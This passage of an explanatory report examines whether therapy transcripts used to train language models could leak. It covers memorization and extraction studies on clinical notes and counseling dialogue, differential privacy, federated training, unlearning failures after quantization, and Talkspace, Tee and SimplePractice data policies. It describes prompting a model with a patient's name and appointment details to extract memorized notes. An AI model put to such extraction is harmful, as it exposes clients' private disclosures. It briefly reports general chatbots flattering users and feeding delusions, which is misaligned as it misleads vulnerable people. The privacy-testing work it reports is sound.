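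Using a small LoRA correction instead of changing all the weights does not eliminate the risk. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) found in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* that these corrections can store 2 to 3.4 bits per number when researchers train them to hold as much as possible. The earlier example, a rank-8 correction to one grid of weights, has 65,536 numbers. At 2 bits each, it could hold about 12,000 tokens chosen at random from the paper's set of 2,048. Ordinary English takes less space because it is more predictable. A full set of corrections covers many grids, so it has room for a large amount of what clients said.

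In a separate experiment, Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the answers that a model was learning to give. Ordinary fine-tuning stored 92 percent of the information in two-digit secrets and 60 percent in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely or never produced the secret in its own answers. Reinforcement learning on counseling conversations could still expose what clients said, because their words would mostly be in the prompts, and Barbero and colleagues found that models can repeat prompts too.

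Further training does not reliably erase what a model has memorized. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) examined Meditron-7B, a medical model, before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned versions retained about 70 percent of the content the model had memorized verbatim from clinical guidelines and research abstracts.

Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text it memorized earlier, though researchers disagree about how much. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that commercial models fine-tuned on some books could then reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of the text of other books. The memorization researcher A. Feder Cooper rejects those figures in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper objects that the study counted matches as short as five words, used prompts with detailed summaries that could give away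 a book's phrasing, and had no control test on books the models had never seen. Cooper accepts that some of the longer matches were genuine and that fine-tuning can reveal text memorized earlier. A company that trained a model on therapy sessions would therefore need to test it again if customers were allowed to fine-tune it.

### Clinical notes and health records

Medical notes resemble therapy records more closely than novels do, and an early study found little leakage from models trained on them. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, on about 1.2 million hospital notes from 27,906 patients. The real names had already been removed, so the researchers inserted invented ones. They then tried to recover each patient's medical conditions by giving the model the patient's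 name.

The model's rankings of possible diagnoses had an AUC of 0.61, better than chance but well below the 0.93 achieved by ranking the diagnoses by how common they were. Adding the patient's name to every sentence before training made almost no difference. Lehman and colleagues concluded that simple methods could not recover meaningful information about individuals. They cautioned that they had tested only BERT, that few of the notes mentioned a name, and that models built to generate text might memorize more.

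Later writers sometimes make the study sound more alarming than it is. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* cites its finding that more than 4 percent of generated sentences with a patient's name also contained one of that patient's true conditions. That result came from the model trained with names in every sentence. A standard BERT not trained on the notes reached 12 percent, so a match can easily be a coincidence. The ordinary hospital model reached 23.5 percent, which Lehman and colleagues considered intriguing but inconclusive.

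A much newer study, *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026), found substantial leakage. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model for three passes on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 family-medicine patients. They then prompted it to write notes about particular patients, varying how much the person asking already knew. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing patients who had each condition from those who did not, counting only generated notes that mentioned the condition.

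| What the person asking knows | Depression | Anxiety | PTSD | Bipolar disorder | HIV | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, job, number of children | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| The same, with name and some medications | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Name, date of birth, date of last visit, provider, practice location | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

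Someone who knew only basic facts about a patient learned almost nothing. A husband could get the details in the last row from his wife's appointment reminder. When the prompt included those details, 95.9 percent of the generated notes contained at least one passage of 30 or more tokens copied from the patient's real notes. The notes with copied passages drew on an average of 2.8 different records. The prompt probably worked so well partly because the real notes began with the same details.

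Ronaghi and colleagues ran the same test on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. With appointment details, the average AUC was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data, so the model was not guessing from age and sex alone. Depression was hard to detect even with appointment details, perhaps because it was so common in the data, but bipolar disorder was much easier.

Not all of the copied text was private. With appointment details, 36 percent of the copied tokens came from templates, such as lists of symptoms that a patient did not have. Of the passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5 percent appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. Doctors often copy text from one visit's note into the next, and Ronaghi and colleagues think this probably increases memorization. A therapist's progress notes could have the same problem, even though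 the conversations they summarize vary from week to week.

The study is closer to a worst case than to an estimate for a typical product. The notes still contained names, every patient in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and the model had no later training as a chatbot. De-identifying the notes before training would make it harder to ask the model about a named person.

*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) reported more reassuring results for another health-record model. Attempts to reconstruct patients' histories worked about as well for people outside the training data as for people in it, and prompts unique to one patient did not make the model disclose depression more often. But planted labels left a weak trace across the group. The two studies used different models, data and attacks, so the second does not refute the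 first. Together they suggest that leakage depends heavily on how a developer prepares the records and trains the model.

### Tests on counseling conversations

No published study appears to have tested what a model memorizes from real therapy transcripts. In the closest test, Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a version of their counseling model on 200 synthetic sessions about depression and anxiety, then tried to distinguish those sessions from 200 others on the same theme. Without formal privacy protection, their best attack had an AUC of 0.74, and a weaker one had 0.57.

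Given one session from the training data and one from outside it, the best attack would identify the training session about three times in four. That is clear evidence that the model retained something, but weak evidence about any particular client. At the settings Xue and colleagues describe, the model would have made 300 passes over each session, which is unusually many, and the attack became more accurate as training went on. A model trained on many thousands of sessions with two or three passes would probably reveal less about which sessions it was trained on.

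The direct evidence on counseling dialogue is that researchers can partly detect which synthetic sessions were in a small, heavily repeated dataset. That someone could extract a real client's words is an inference from books, emails and medical notes. The inference is reasonable because nothing about therapy prevents a model from memorizing sessions, but the rates could be quite different. Sessions contain less template text than medical notes, which should reduce copying overall but make whatever the model does copy more revealing. Clients also seldom say their full names, which makes it harder to ask a model about a particular person, unless the developer leaves the name and appointment date at the top of each transcript.

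A company or clinic that already holds transcripts could measure the risk directly. It could fine-tune a model on some clients' sessions, leave similar clients' sessions out of the training data, and then ask the model about both groups using only what a spouse or employer would know. Ronaghi and colleagues ran a test of this kind while keeping all their patients' text inside a secure system, so a therapy platform could do the same without publishing any client's words.

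## Training on substitute data or with formal protection

A developer can avoid much of the risk to clients by training on data other than their sessions. If it does use their sessions, it can limit how much any one person's words change the model.

### Published sessions

Some real sessions are already available to researchers. The 1,610 sessions that Chen and colleagues studied came from Alexander Street, a publisher of academic collections. Professionals had transcribed them from audio, and the researchers received them with identifying details removed. The publisher's license covers research, education and other noncommercial uses, so a company could not rely on it to build a product for sale. Chen and colleagues used the sessions under this license, without new agreements with the 37 clients. They did not need approval from a review board because they had no access to identifiers.

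*MentalChat16K* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes material from 378 sessions between health coaches and people caring for dying relatives. The caregivers had joined a clinical trial of problem-solving therapy and signed a form explaining the trial's risks and benefits. A language model running on the researchers' own machines rewrote each page of transcript as one question and one answer, and people then checked the results for identifying details. The group running the trial consented to the release, but caregivers who joined the trial had not necessarily agreed to appear in a public AI dataset, even in paraphrase.

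Xu and colleagues used a local model to avoid uploading patient data to a commercial service. Psych8k, an earlier collection based on 260 counseling recordings, contains real interactions that GPT-4 rewrote, according to *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025). GPT-4 runs on company servers, so this meant sending some version of the sessions to an outside company.

DAIC-WOZ is a widely used set of recorded interviews in which a virtual interviewer asked 189 people screening questions about their mental health. In *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used 106 of these interviews to build a model that supervises trainee therapists, although the interviews contain no therapy. They reported 95.5 percent accuracy at identifying counseling techniques in 22 test sessions. The labels came from pattern-matching rules, so the score may mostly show that the model learned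 those rules.

### Acted sessions and rewritten clients

Acted sessions avoid most of the consent problem because the person speaking as the client is playing a part. AnnoMI contains 133 demonstrations of motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that helps people find their own reasons to change. KokoroChat contains 6,589 text sessions in Japanese in which trained counselors play both roles. A counselor could still borrow a real client's story, so dataset creators should tell the actors not to.

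*CounselTraj* (Qi and Inaba, 2026) compared acted sessions with dialogues written by language models. The acted sessions, from KokoroChat, averaged about 36 exchanges, while the synthetic sets averaged between 6 and 18. Clients in the acted sessions wrote short messages at first, longer ones as the session went on, and short ones again near the end. Synthetic clients tended to give most of their story at the start. In one synthetic set, 67 percent of the counselor's messages ended with a question mark.

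Qi and Inaba then trained a model on the acted sessions to plan the sequence of moves in a conversation, such as a question, a short answer or a disclosure. They used its plans to lengthen existing synthetic dialogues. Two language models used as judges scored one set at 1.93 out of 5 before lengthening and 4.28 after. Simply telling a model to lengthen the dialogues raised the score to only 2.49. Acted sessions can therefore supply some of the structure that synthetic ones lack.

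PsyDial's 2,382 Chinese dialogues keep what real counselors wrote, but a language model rewrote the clients' side. Qi and Inaba found that these clients, like fully synthetic ones, talked most at the beginning, so the rewriting probably removed part of what made the sessions realistic. Rewriting only the clients' side also leaves a privacy problem, because counselors repeat what clients tell them. If a counselor wrote "You're afraid your husband will find out about Marcus," rewriting the client's messages would not hide the affair.

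### Dialogues written by experts

A Dartmouth College team tried several kinds of training data for its therapy chatbot, Therabot. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project, described them on the podcast Depresh Mode (2025). The team began in 2019 with posts from peer-support forums. When someone told the resulting model that they were depressed and asked what to do, it answered that it felt too depressed to get out of bed.

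The team next trained a new model on thousands of videos made to teach therapists. According to *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?*, some showed consenting patients and others actors. The model often answered "Mm-hm" and, within a few turns, blamed the user's problems on their mother. About one in ten of its responses was both acceptable and personalized.

Finally, the team wrote its own dialogues, and a second expert reviewed each one before training. About nine in ten responses then met the standard. By 2025, more than 100 people had spent over 100,000 hours on the work.

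Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that in a randomized trial with a waiting-list comparison group, depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among Therabot users and anxiety symptoms by 31 percent. Jacobson told Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now* that the trial used versions of Therabot built on two open models, Falcon and Llama 2, and that staff monitored every message in near real time.

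Therabot is good evidence that a developer can build a helpful therapy chatbot without training its final version on clients' sessions. It is weaker evidence that real sessions would add nothing, because the trial did not include a version trained on them. The team also tested its datasets at different times, with models that predated ChatGPT. A therapist nodding at a client can often respond well with just "Mm-hm", and a more capable model might learn when that response is useless in text.

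Developers can also ask people what they want from a counselor. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 335 people who had experienced mental health problems and used their answers to build simulated patients, whose preferences guided a model's training and testing. In a blind comparison, clinicians preferred this model's responses to the original model's on every criterion, including empathy and safety. The respondents gave their opinions about counseling without disclosing anything they had told a counselor.

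### Synthetic clients with real people behind them

A fully synthetic dataset can be created without data from any real client. For *The Thinking Therapist* (2025), a program assembled patient profiles by picking traits at random from lists, and a language model wrote both sides of 100 sessions. The author reviewed the transcripts and kept the 50 that scored highest.

Other synthetic sessions are based on real people's problems. *CPsyCoun* (2024) reconstructed dialogues from written counseling reports. Xue and colleagues used about 11,000 descriptions of people's problems from two public Chinese counseling websites. A model cleaned up the descriptions and added missing context, and other models turned them into 5,700 sessions. Someone who had asked one of those sites for advice about an affair could have an invented conversation about it in the training data.

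Making synthetic clients more realistic can require using more of a real person's language. In *Words Caught in the Heart*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a client simulator a profile of each source client's speech habits, including favorite filler words and how often the client hedged. Human evaluators judged its lines AI-like in 7.2 percent of ratings, compared with 43 to 67 percent for other simulators. Most of the source clients came from PsyDial, where a model had already rewritten their words. If a developer took the profiles from unedited sessions, the simulated client's speech habits could help someone close to the real client, such as a spouse, recognize them.

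### How much real sessions improve a model

The case for training on real sessions depends on whether they produce a better counselor than substitute data does. Xu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning seven models on the caregiver interviews, on synthetic counseling questions and answers written by GPT-3.5, or on both. Two language models then graded the answers to 200 online forum questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

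Models averaged between 7.66 and 7.80 after training on the interviews and between 7.85 and 8.04 after training on synthetic data. All seven scored higher with the synthetic data. One model that scored 7.99 without extra training fell to 7.76 after training on the interviews. Training on both datasets beat training on synthetic data alone in only one case, by 0.01.

The two judge models gave different results, however. GPT-4 nearly always ranked the models trained on synthetic data higher, possibly because a related model had generated that data. Google's Gemini usually ranked the models trained on interviews higher. Four human evaluators ranked the synthetic version higher in six of the seven comparisons, but they were a postdoctoral researcher and three master's students with backgrounds in computer science and medicine, not therapists.

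The comparison also put the real data at a disadvantage. The interviews covered one kind of problem, caring for a dying relative, while the test questions came from general mental health forums. The real dataset was also smaller, with 6,338 examples compared with 9,775 synthetic ones. Paraphrasing had turned the interviews into separate questions and answers, which removed most of the back-and-forth before training. The study shows that heavily edited real sessions do not necessarily outperform cheap synthetic data, but it did not test what complete transcripts would add.

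*Transition-Matrix Regularization for Next Dialogue Act Prediction in Counselling Conversations* (2026) tested whether synthetic data helps when a developer already has some real data. The task was to predict what kind of move, such as a question, would come next in a conversation. Adding synthetic examples until they made up 81 percent of the training set had no consistent benefit for five pretrained models, whose scores changed by between −0.018 and +0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the score of a much simpler model with no pretraining rose from 0.097 to 0.234.

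The best argument for training on real sessions is that Gong and colleagues found synthetic dialogues to lack responsiveness. Detailed instructions could change the overall shape of the synthetic conversations, raising the share that ended with the client in a positive mood from 53 to 58 percent, closer to the 67 percent in real peer-support chats. But the instructions did little for responsiveness, and three newer models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each closed less than 15 percent of the responsiveness gap between synthetic and real conversations.

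Gong and colleagues measured the dialogues, so how much the gap harms a model trained on them is uncertain. A fair test would fine-tune copies of the same model on equal amounts of complete real, acted or synthetic sessions, then have therapists judge whole conversations without knowing which copy produced them. A developer that wants access to clients' transcripts should be able to show that real sessions have a clear advantage in such a test.

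### Differential privacy

If real sessions do turn out to be worth using, differential privacy can limit what the model reveals about any one of them. The definition compares two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one includes a particular session and the other does not. A training process *M* has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *S* of models it might produce:

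Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely any result can become because of that session. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails, and a guarantee with δ = 0 is called pure. With a pure guarantee of ε = 0.5, including the session can make any result at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely. If the married woman's employer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the session was in the training data, studying the model can raise his estimate to no more than 62 percent, whatever else he knows about her.

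The usual training method adds two steps to the ordinary process. For each example, the program computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the weights should change to reduce the error. It then shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit *C*, which is called clipping. Finally, it adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients:

update = (1/*B*) × [Σ *gᵢ* × min(1, *C*/‖*gᵢ*‖) + noise]

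Here *gᵢ* is the gradient from example *i*, ‖*gᵢ*‖ is its length, and *B* is the number of examples in the batch. Clipping limits how much an unusual story can change the model, and the noise hides whether the story was in the training data. The model can still learn a pattern that appears in thousands of sessions, but the noise may obscure a rare problem, so the model could learn less about the clients whose situations are least familiar to it.

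### Protecting a session or a client

A developer has to choose what the guarantee covers. A guarantee that covers one session is much weaker for a client who has attended many, because removing her from the data means removing all her sessions, and each removal can multiply the limit by another e^0.5.

| Sessions from one client | Epsilon for the client | Limit on the likelihood ratio | Highest estimate, starting from 50% |
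|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 4 | 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 10 | 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 30 | 15 | 3.3 million | 99.99997% |

These are worst-case limits, and a real attacker might learn far less. But a limit of 3.3 million gives a client with 30 sessions almost no assurance. A company could truthfully advertise ε = 0.5 without mentioning that this applies to a single session.

The solution is to treat everything from one client as a single unit and clip her total contribution. This also protects the coworker she talks about, as long as he does not appear in anyone else's sessions. The approach needs many clients because the noise added in training must be large enough to hide any one of them. That noise would greatly degrade a model trained on the 37 clients in the Alexander Street sample, but a platform with hundreds of thousands of clients could spread the same noise across far more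 people.

### The cost in quality

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters that it trained from scratch with differential privacy. Google detected no memorization when it prompted the model with passages from its training data. It said the model was about as useful as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier. The privacy guarantee (ε ≤ 2) covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A full therapy session would usually fill several sequences, so the guarantee would be weaker for a session and weaker still for all of a client's sessions.

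Differential privacy should reduce performance less in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, because the model has already learned language from public text. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021), Yu, Naik and colleagues fine-tuned a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Accuracy was 90.2 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and 87.8 percent with differential privacy at ε = 6.7. Counseling someone is much harder than choosing among three labels, so the drop in performance could be larger for a therapy model.

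### Federated training

Federated training lets several clinics train a model together without pooling their transcripts. Each clinic trains a copy on its own sessions and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server. The server averages the changes and sends back the updated model, and the process repeats.

Xue and colleagues ran this as a simulation on one machine with their synthetic sessions. In their main setup, ten simulated sites each held sessions on a different topic and sent LoRA corrections to the server over 100 rounds. In a smaller experiment, a model trained on 100 sessions from one site scored 1.99 out of a possible 2.25, while a model trained across six sites with different topics scored 2.13. Small clinics with different kinds of clients could therefore gain from training a model together, although real clinics would also differ in how they write and store records.

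Keeping transcripts at the clinic protects them from a break-in at the central server, but the shared model can still memorize them, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training text from the weight changes that a clinic sends. Consent also remains an issue, because training is a secondary use of the transcripts wherever they are stored.

Xue and colleagues combined federated training with differential privacy. Each site clipped its whole update to a length of 1 and added noise before sending it. They reported that this reduced privacy leakage with no significant loss of quality, but the reduction was tiny. With two sites, noise at ε = 1 lowered the AUC of their best membership inference attack from 0.737 to 0.725. The noise slightly raised the AUC of another attack, from 0.692 to 0.695.

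The stated privacy guarantee is also weaker than it looks. The paper's formula sets the noise for a single update, but each site sends 100, and the privacy loss accumulates. Standard methods for calculating the total give an ε of about 12 over the 100 rounds.

It is also hard to see how training worked, because the noise that the formula requires should have ruined the model. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise added to each number has a standard deviation of about 4.8. A rank-16 LoRA correction to one 4,096 by 4,096 grid has 131,072 numbers, so the combined noise would have a length of about 1,750, while the clipped update has a length of at most 1. The experiment may have used much less noise than the formula requires, in which case the guarantee would not hold.

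Averaging over thousands of sites could reduce the noise to a tolerable level, but ten clinics are too few. A small group of clinics would do better to protect each therapy client instead of each site. They could add secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of the clinics' updates.

### Keeping the text and the model inside

A clinic can also restrict who uses the sessions and the model. A developer could run its training program inside a closed system like that of CRIS, the London psychiatric database, instead of taking the transcripts out.

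Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model in under three hours on a single older graphics chip, and suggest that a clinic could do the same with its own sessions over a weekend. If only the clinic's therapists can use the resulting model, outsiders such as a client's husband cannot question it. The clinic would still have to guard against curious staff, and a developer hoping to sell the model widely would gain little from this arrangement.

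### Removing a client after training

A client may withdraw her consent after the model has learned from her sessions. The surest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without them, which may take hours for a small fine-tuned model but could cost millions of dollars for a large pretrained one.

Removing a client's data can take less retraining if the developer plans for it before training. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each, and combining their predictions. If someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the model that used their data. A counseling company could similarly train a separate LoRA adapter for each group of clients. The drawback is that each model or adapter learns from fewer people.

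Other unlearning methods adjust the finished model to make it less likely to produce the unwanted text. In *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues tested such methods on a task similar to a client's request to have their data removed. They fine-tuned models on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, then tried to remove what the models had learned about some of them. None of the methods they tested reliably made a model behave as if it had never been trained on those authors.

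Information can also return after it seems to have been removed. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities. After unlearning, the models retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. The figure rose to 83 percent after the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight with fewer digits, a routine step for running them on cheaper hardware.

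A company that relies on such a method should not tell a client that it has deleted her data from the model just because the model has stopped repeating it. It could promise more if it kept a record of which sessions went into each part of the model and retrained that part on request. Even then, it could not remove her sessions from copies of the model that others had already downloaded.

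## What therapy platforms, note-taking tools and chatbots do with conversations

Developers can train on acted sessions, or add differential privacy when they train on real ones, but US law rarely requires either. A client's protection therefore depends largely on the terms of the company that holds her conversations. Some note-taking vendors delete every transcript within about a week. Talkspace has used years of therapy records to build a chatbot that it sells for $19.99 a month.

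### Talkspace's records and terms

Talkspace has offered therapy by text since 2012. Under its *Informed Consent*, clients agree that the company records their communication with their therapists and keeps transcripts in their medical records. According to Proof News, chief executive Jon Cohen told an investment conference that Talkspace had "8 billion words, 140 million messages, 6.2 million assessments". The number of messages is about 575 times the number of turns in the collection that Chen and colleagues studied. If Talkspace can link the assessments to the messages, it could study which conversations came before a client improved.

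Talkspace's privacy policy of July 17, 2025 allows the company to "build, modify, and develop new products" using chat transcripts, audio and video communication, and documents that clients share. Talkspace advises anyone uncomfortable with how it uses information not to use the service. Proof News reports that European users can opt out of some uses of their data but that US users have no similar option.

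A US client can ask Talkspace to delete her data by sending a form and a copy of her photo ID. The company will agree unless the law prevents it or an exception applies. Because the transcript is part of her medical record, which providers generally have to keep for years, an exception could easily cover the messages she most wants to remove. The policy does not address what happens to a model already trained on them.

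Talkspace clients must give written authorization and enroll separately in any university study that would disclose their protected health information, but the company doesn't ask them to sign such a form before it develops a product. HIPAA partly explains the difference, since a company doesn't need authorization if it de-identifies the records first. But clients might reasonably care more about their records being used for a commercial chatbot than for a university study.

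In 2022, three US senators wrote to Talkspace, concerned that it might be letting companies such as Google and Facebook use patient data. John Reilly, its chief legal officer, replied that "all data related to their treatment is strictly used for therapeutic purposes". The senators had asked about technology companies, and Talkspace could argue that a mental health chatbot has a therapeutic purpose. But a client reading this reply in 2022 would more likely have thought it meant her own therapy. The promise was vaguer than Crisis Text Line's promise about commercial use, but it creates a similar problem for conversations that clients had while it was in effect.

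New York City got stricter limits on how Talkspace uses data than an individual client can get. The city pays for a Talkspace program in which more than 45,000 teenagers have enrolled. In 2024, parent advocates accused Talkspace of sharing teenagers' personal information with technology companies through trackers on its website, and Talkspace later agreed to change its data policy with the city. A city spokesperson told Proof News that the arrangement now prohibits any use of the data except to provide the service. Other large customers, such as employers and insurers, could ask for the same restriction.

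### How Talkspace built Tee

In August 2025, Talkspace told investors that it was building language models from its own de-identified clinical data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Talkspace boosts AI investments, plans to build out behavioral health LLMs*. Cohen argued for this on the grounds that general chatbots were not built for mental health. On a podcast published by TD Cowen (2026), he said that they flatter users instead of challenging them, which can feed delusions. He called Talkspace's alternative "a mental health LLM on top of other LLMs", which suggests that the company fine-tuned existing models rather than pretraining its own. In Talkspace's *Q4 2025 Earnings* (2026), he told investors that the model was "trained and fine-tuned" on the company's mental health data.

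Talkspace (2026) announced the product, called Tee, on June 9. It is open to adults, monitors conversations for ten kinds of risk, and can refer a user to a human clinician. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reported that Talkspace had built it on about 450 million pieces of therapy-related data, including diagnoses, interventions, treatment goals and appointment notes. A "piece" of data could be a whole note or a single entry on a form, so it is hard to tell from this figure how many clients' records went into the model. Clinicians write most of the kinds of data listed, but the Chamber's article also describes the source as anonymized data of patient interactions, and Proof News reports that the message collection helped train the chatbot.

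The Chamber's article also says the users consented to share this data, but it does not mention a separate opt-in. If they consented by accepting the privacy policy, that was the weakest of the five kinds of consent compared earlier. Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, contrasted such agreements with the informed consent process in human therapy. "They just click it," she told Proof News. The Chamber notes that some legal observers doubt whether tools like Tee fully satisfy HIPAA's de-identification requirements.

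Anyone over 18 can subscribe to Tee and question it for as long as they like, so memorization matters more in Tee than in a model that only a clinic's therapists can use. Neither the launch announcement nor the Chamber's article mentions differential privacy or a test for memorized text. Talkspace may have done such tests without publicizing them, and publishing the results could do a lot to reassure its former clients.

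Talkspace may also license its models to others. Asked about licensing, Cohen said that "all of that is possible and on the table" (Behavioral Health Business, *Talkspace Has Big Plans for Its LLMs*, 2025). A licensee that received a copy of the weights would also receive whatever the model had memorized.

Some of Talkspace's uses of conversations are easier to defend. Since 2019 its software has scanned messages for signs of suicide risk and alerted the client's own therapist, who decides what to do. Cohen said in 2025 that retraining this software on newer data had raised its accuracy from 83 to 92 percent. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events, because if 5 percent of clients were at risk, software that never raised an alarm would be 95 percent accurate. The share of at-risk clients the software detects would be more informative. Still, a client whose messages help train the alert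 may benefit from it during her own treatment, but she would have to buy a subscription to benefit from Tee.

### What Tee does with its own users' chats

Tee's privacy policy of May 14, 2026 used the same words as Talkspace's therapy policy to allow the company to build new products with transcripts of users' conversations with Tee. Talkspace's *Tee Privacy Policy* (2026), dated November 10, gives more detail about the outside companies that help run the service. Google, Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Anthropic may process parts of conversations for functions such as security. Their contracts forbid them to train on this text, or to keep it unless the law requires it. Talkspace also promises to get the user's explicit permission before sending these companies anything.

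Those restrictions apply to the suppliers and do not prevent Talkspace, which makes the models that write Tee's replies, from training on the chats. A user who reads only that third parties are barred from training on her conversations could easily conclude that Talkspace will not train on them either.

Talkspace advertises "HIPAA-grade" protection for Tee, which describes a level of security and does not mean that HIPAA applies. The company says that Tee does not provide therapy, and its November policy applies its HIPAA notice to users who become Talkspace members. Someone who pays for Tee herself may have to rely on the FTC and state law for protection, as she would with any consumer chatbot.

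Two parts of Talkspace's November policy would matter to someone like Jennifer Kamrass, whose former employer used her therapy messages in court. Talkspace does not give employers who sponsor Tee any individual's transcripts or usage history. The app also has no button for downloading a conversation, although users can request a copy of their data by email. A court could presumably order a user to make that request, so the lack of a button mostly protects users from other people who get hold of their phones.

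### The sale to Universal Health Services

Universal Health Services, a hospital company with more than 380 inpatient behavioral health facilities, completed its purchase of Talkspace on August 17 (Universal Health Services, 2026). According to Fierce Healthcare's *Universal Health Services closes $835M Talkspace acquisition*, Talkspace is now a wholly owned subsidiary but keeps its brand, and Cohen still runs it. He expects the biggest change to be referrals between the two companies, so a patient who leaves one of the hospitals could continue treatment with a Talkspace therapist.

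The 2025 privacy policy already allowed Talkspace to disclose personal data to an acquirer. A client who began writing to a therapist at a start-up could therefore find that a hospital chain now controls her messages, without having made a new decision. Combining the two companies' records could help clinicians who treat the same person. It could also give Talkspace more material for later versions of Tee, although the announcement describes no such plan. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce notes that Universal Health Services' hospitals give Tee a ready supply of possible users, so the company has a commercial reason to improve the chatbot.

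### BetterHelp, Grow Therapy and Spring Health

BetterHelp, Talkspace's best-known competitor, is under an FTC order that restricts its disclosure of data to outsiders but does not clearly restrict its own use of messages. It has offered clients a "shred" button that removes a message from their account but may not delete it from the company's records.

Grow Therapy, which connects clients with therapists who take insurance, says it does not use data to train "external, third-party AI models". That would rule out giving sessions to OpenAI for training, but not using them to train a model Grow built for itself, a distinction clients might miss. Clients can ask Grow to delete their data, but it keeps some, including what belongs to the medical record.

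Spring Health, which provides therapy through employers, explains in *How Your Session Recording Is (and Isn't) Used* that it deletes the audio once it has a transcript, then stores a de-identified version for quality monitoring. The company promises never to sell session data or use it for purposes unrelated to the client's treatment. But it also describes quality monitoring as a way to improve outcomes across the platform, which also helps other clients. Both statements can be true only if "your treatment" is read fairly broadly. Few clients would object to quality checks, but the same reading could later cover training a model to do them.

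### SimplePractice's retained transcripts

SimplePractice's retention program is a good test of how much a company can do with conversations without training models on them. Its note-taker deletes the audio as soon as it has a transcript, and it used to delete the transcript once the therapist signed the note, or after seven days. On an earlier help page, SimplePractice promised not to start keeping transcripts until therapists could opt out. It kept that promise, but made retention the default for therapists who first enabled the tool on or after June 16, 2026.

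According to SimplePractice (2026), three automated tools then search the transcript for identifiers and replace them with placeholders such as "[REDACTED_PERSON_1]". The company says it also screens for and removes "unique stories", which Safe Harbor's list does not specifically require. It then stores the text without any link to the client, therapist or appointment, a step it calls de-coupling.

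Removing unique stories addresses the weakness Wen and Li found in ordinary masking, but SimplePractice's published example makes the task look easier than it is. The example is a short summary in a clinician's voice, with a full name, a street address and a phone number to remove. A real transcript would contain lines like "He was away the weekend I stayed with my coworker," in which software might find no listed identifier.

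SimplePractice's *Transcript retention FAQs* claims that nobody can re-identify a retained transcript, but the company gives no figure for how many identifiers its tools miss. Its access limits and audit logs are stronger grounds for confidence.

Once transcripts are de-coupled, SimplePractice cannot tell which client each one came from, so it says it cannot delete one on request. Its engineers can read the pooled transcripts to improve the product, but a client can no longer withdraw hers once it enters the pool. *Do Not Retain Therapy Session Transcripts*, a page by the competing vendor Quill Therapy Solutions, argues that consent is meaningful only if clients and therapists understand this beforehand. To give clients time to reconsider, a company could hold each transcript for a month under a code that only the client's therapist could match to her, and then remove the link.

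SimplePractice also says that de-coupling protects clients from subpoenas, because the company could not find a particular person's sessions. That would help a woman whose husband subpoenaed her sessions in a divorce. But a court could still demand the whole pool in a lawsuit against SimplePractice itself, just as the copyright litigation against OpenAI led to demands for users' logs in bulk.

SimplePractice says it uses the transcripts to revise its note-taker's instructions and that no AI system learns directly from them. It also told ClearHealthCosts that it does not use them to build products that deliver therapy. The note-taker uses an Anthropic model running on Amazon's servers, and neither supplier may train on the text. If SimplePractice follows this description, the risk that a model repeats a client's sentence to a stranger is very small, but the client's words remain in a database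 that the company could use differently under new terms.

A good reason to keep some transcripts is to check AI notes for errors. ClearHealthCosts (2026) describes AI notes offered by another company, Alma, that mentioned suicidal thoughts or sexual abuse when nobody had raised either in the session. Alma said it was working on the problem. An error like that could stay in a client's record for years, and the most direct way to find it is to compare the note with the transcript. But a company could do this with sessions from clients who had opted in, or during the week before deletion, without including every new therapist's clients by default.

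### Blueprint and the vendors that delete

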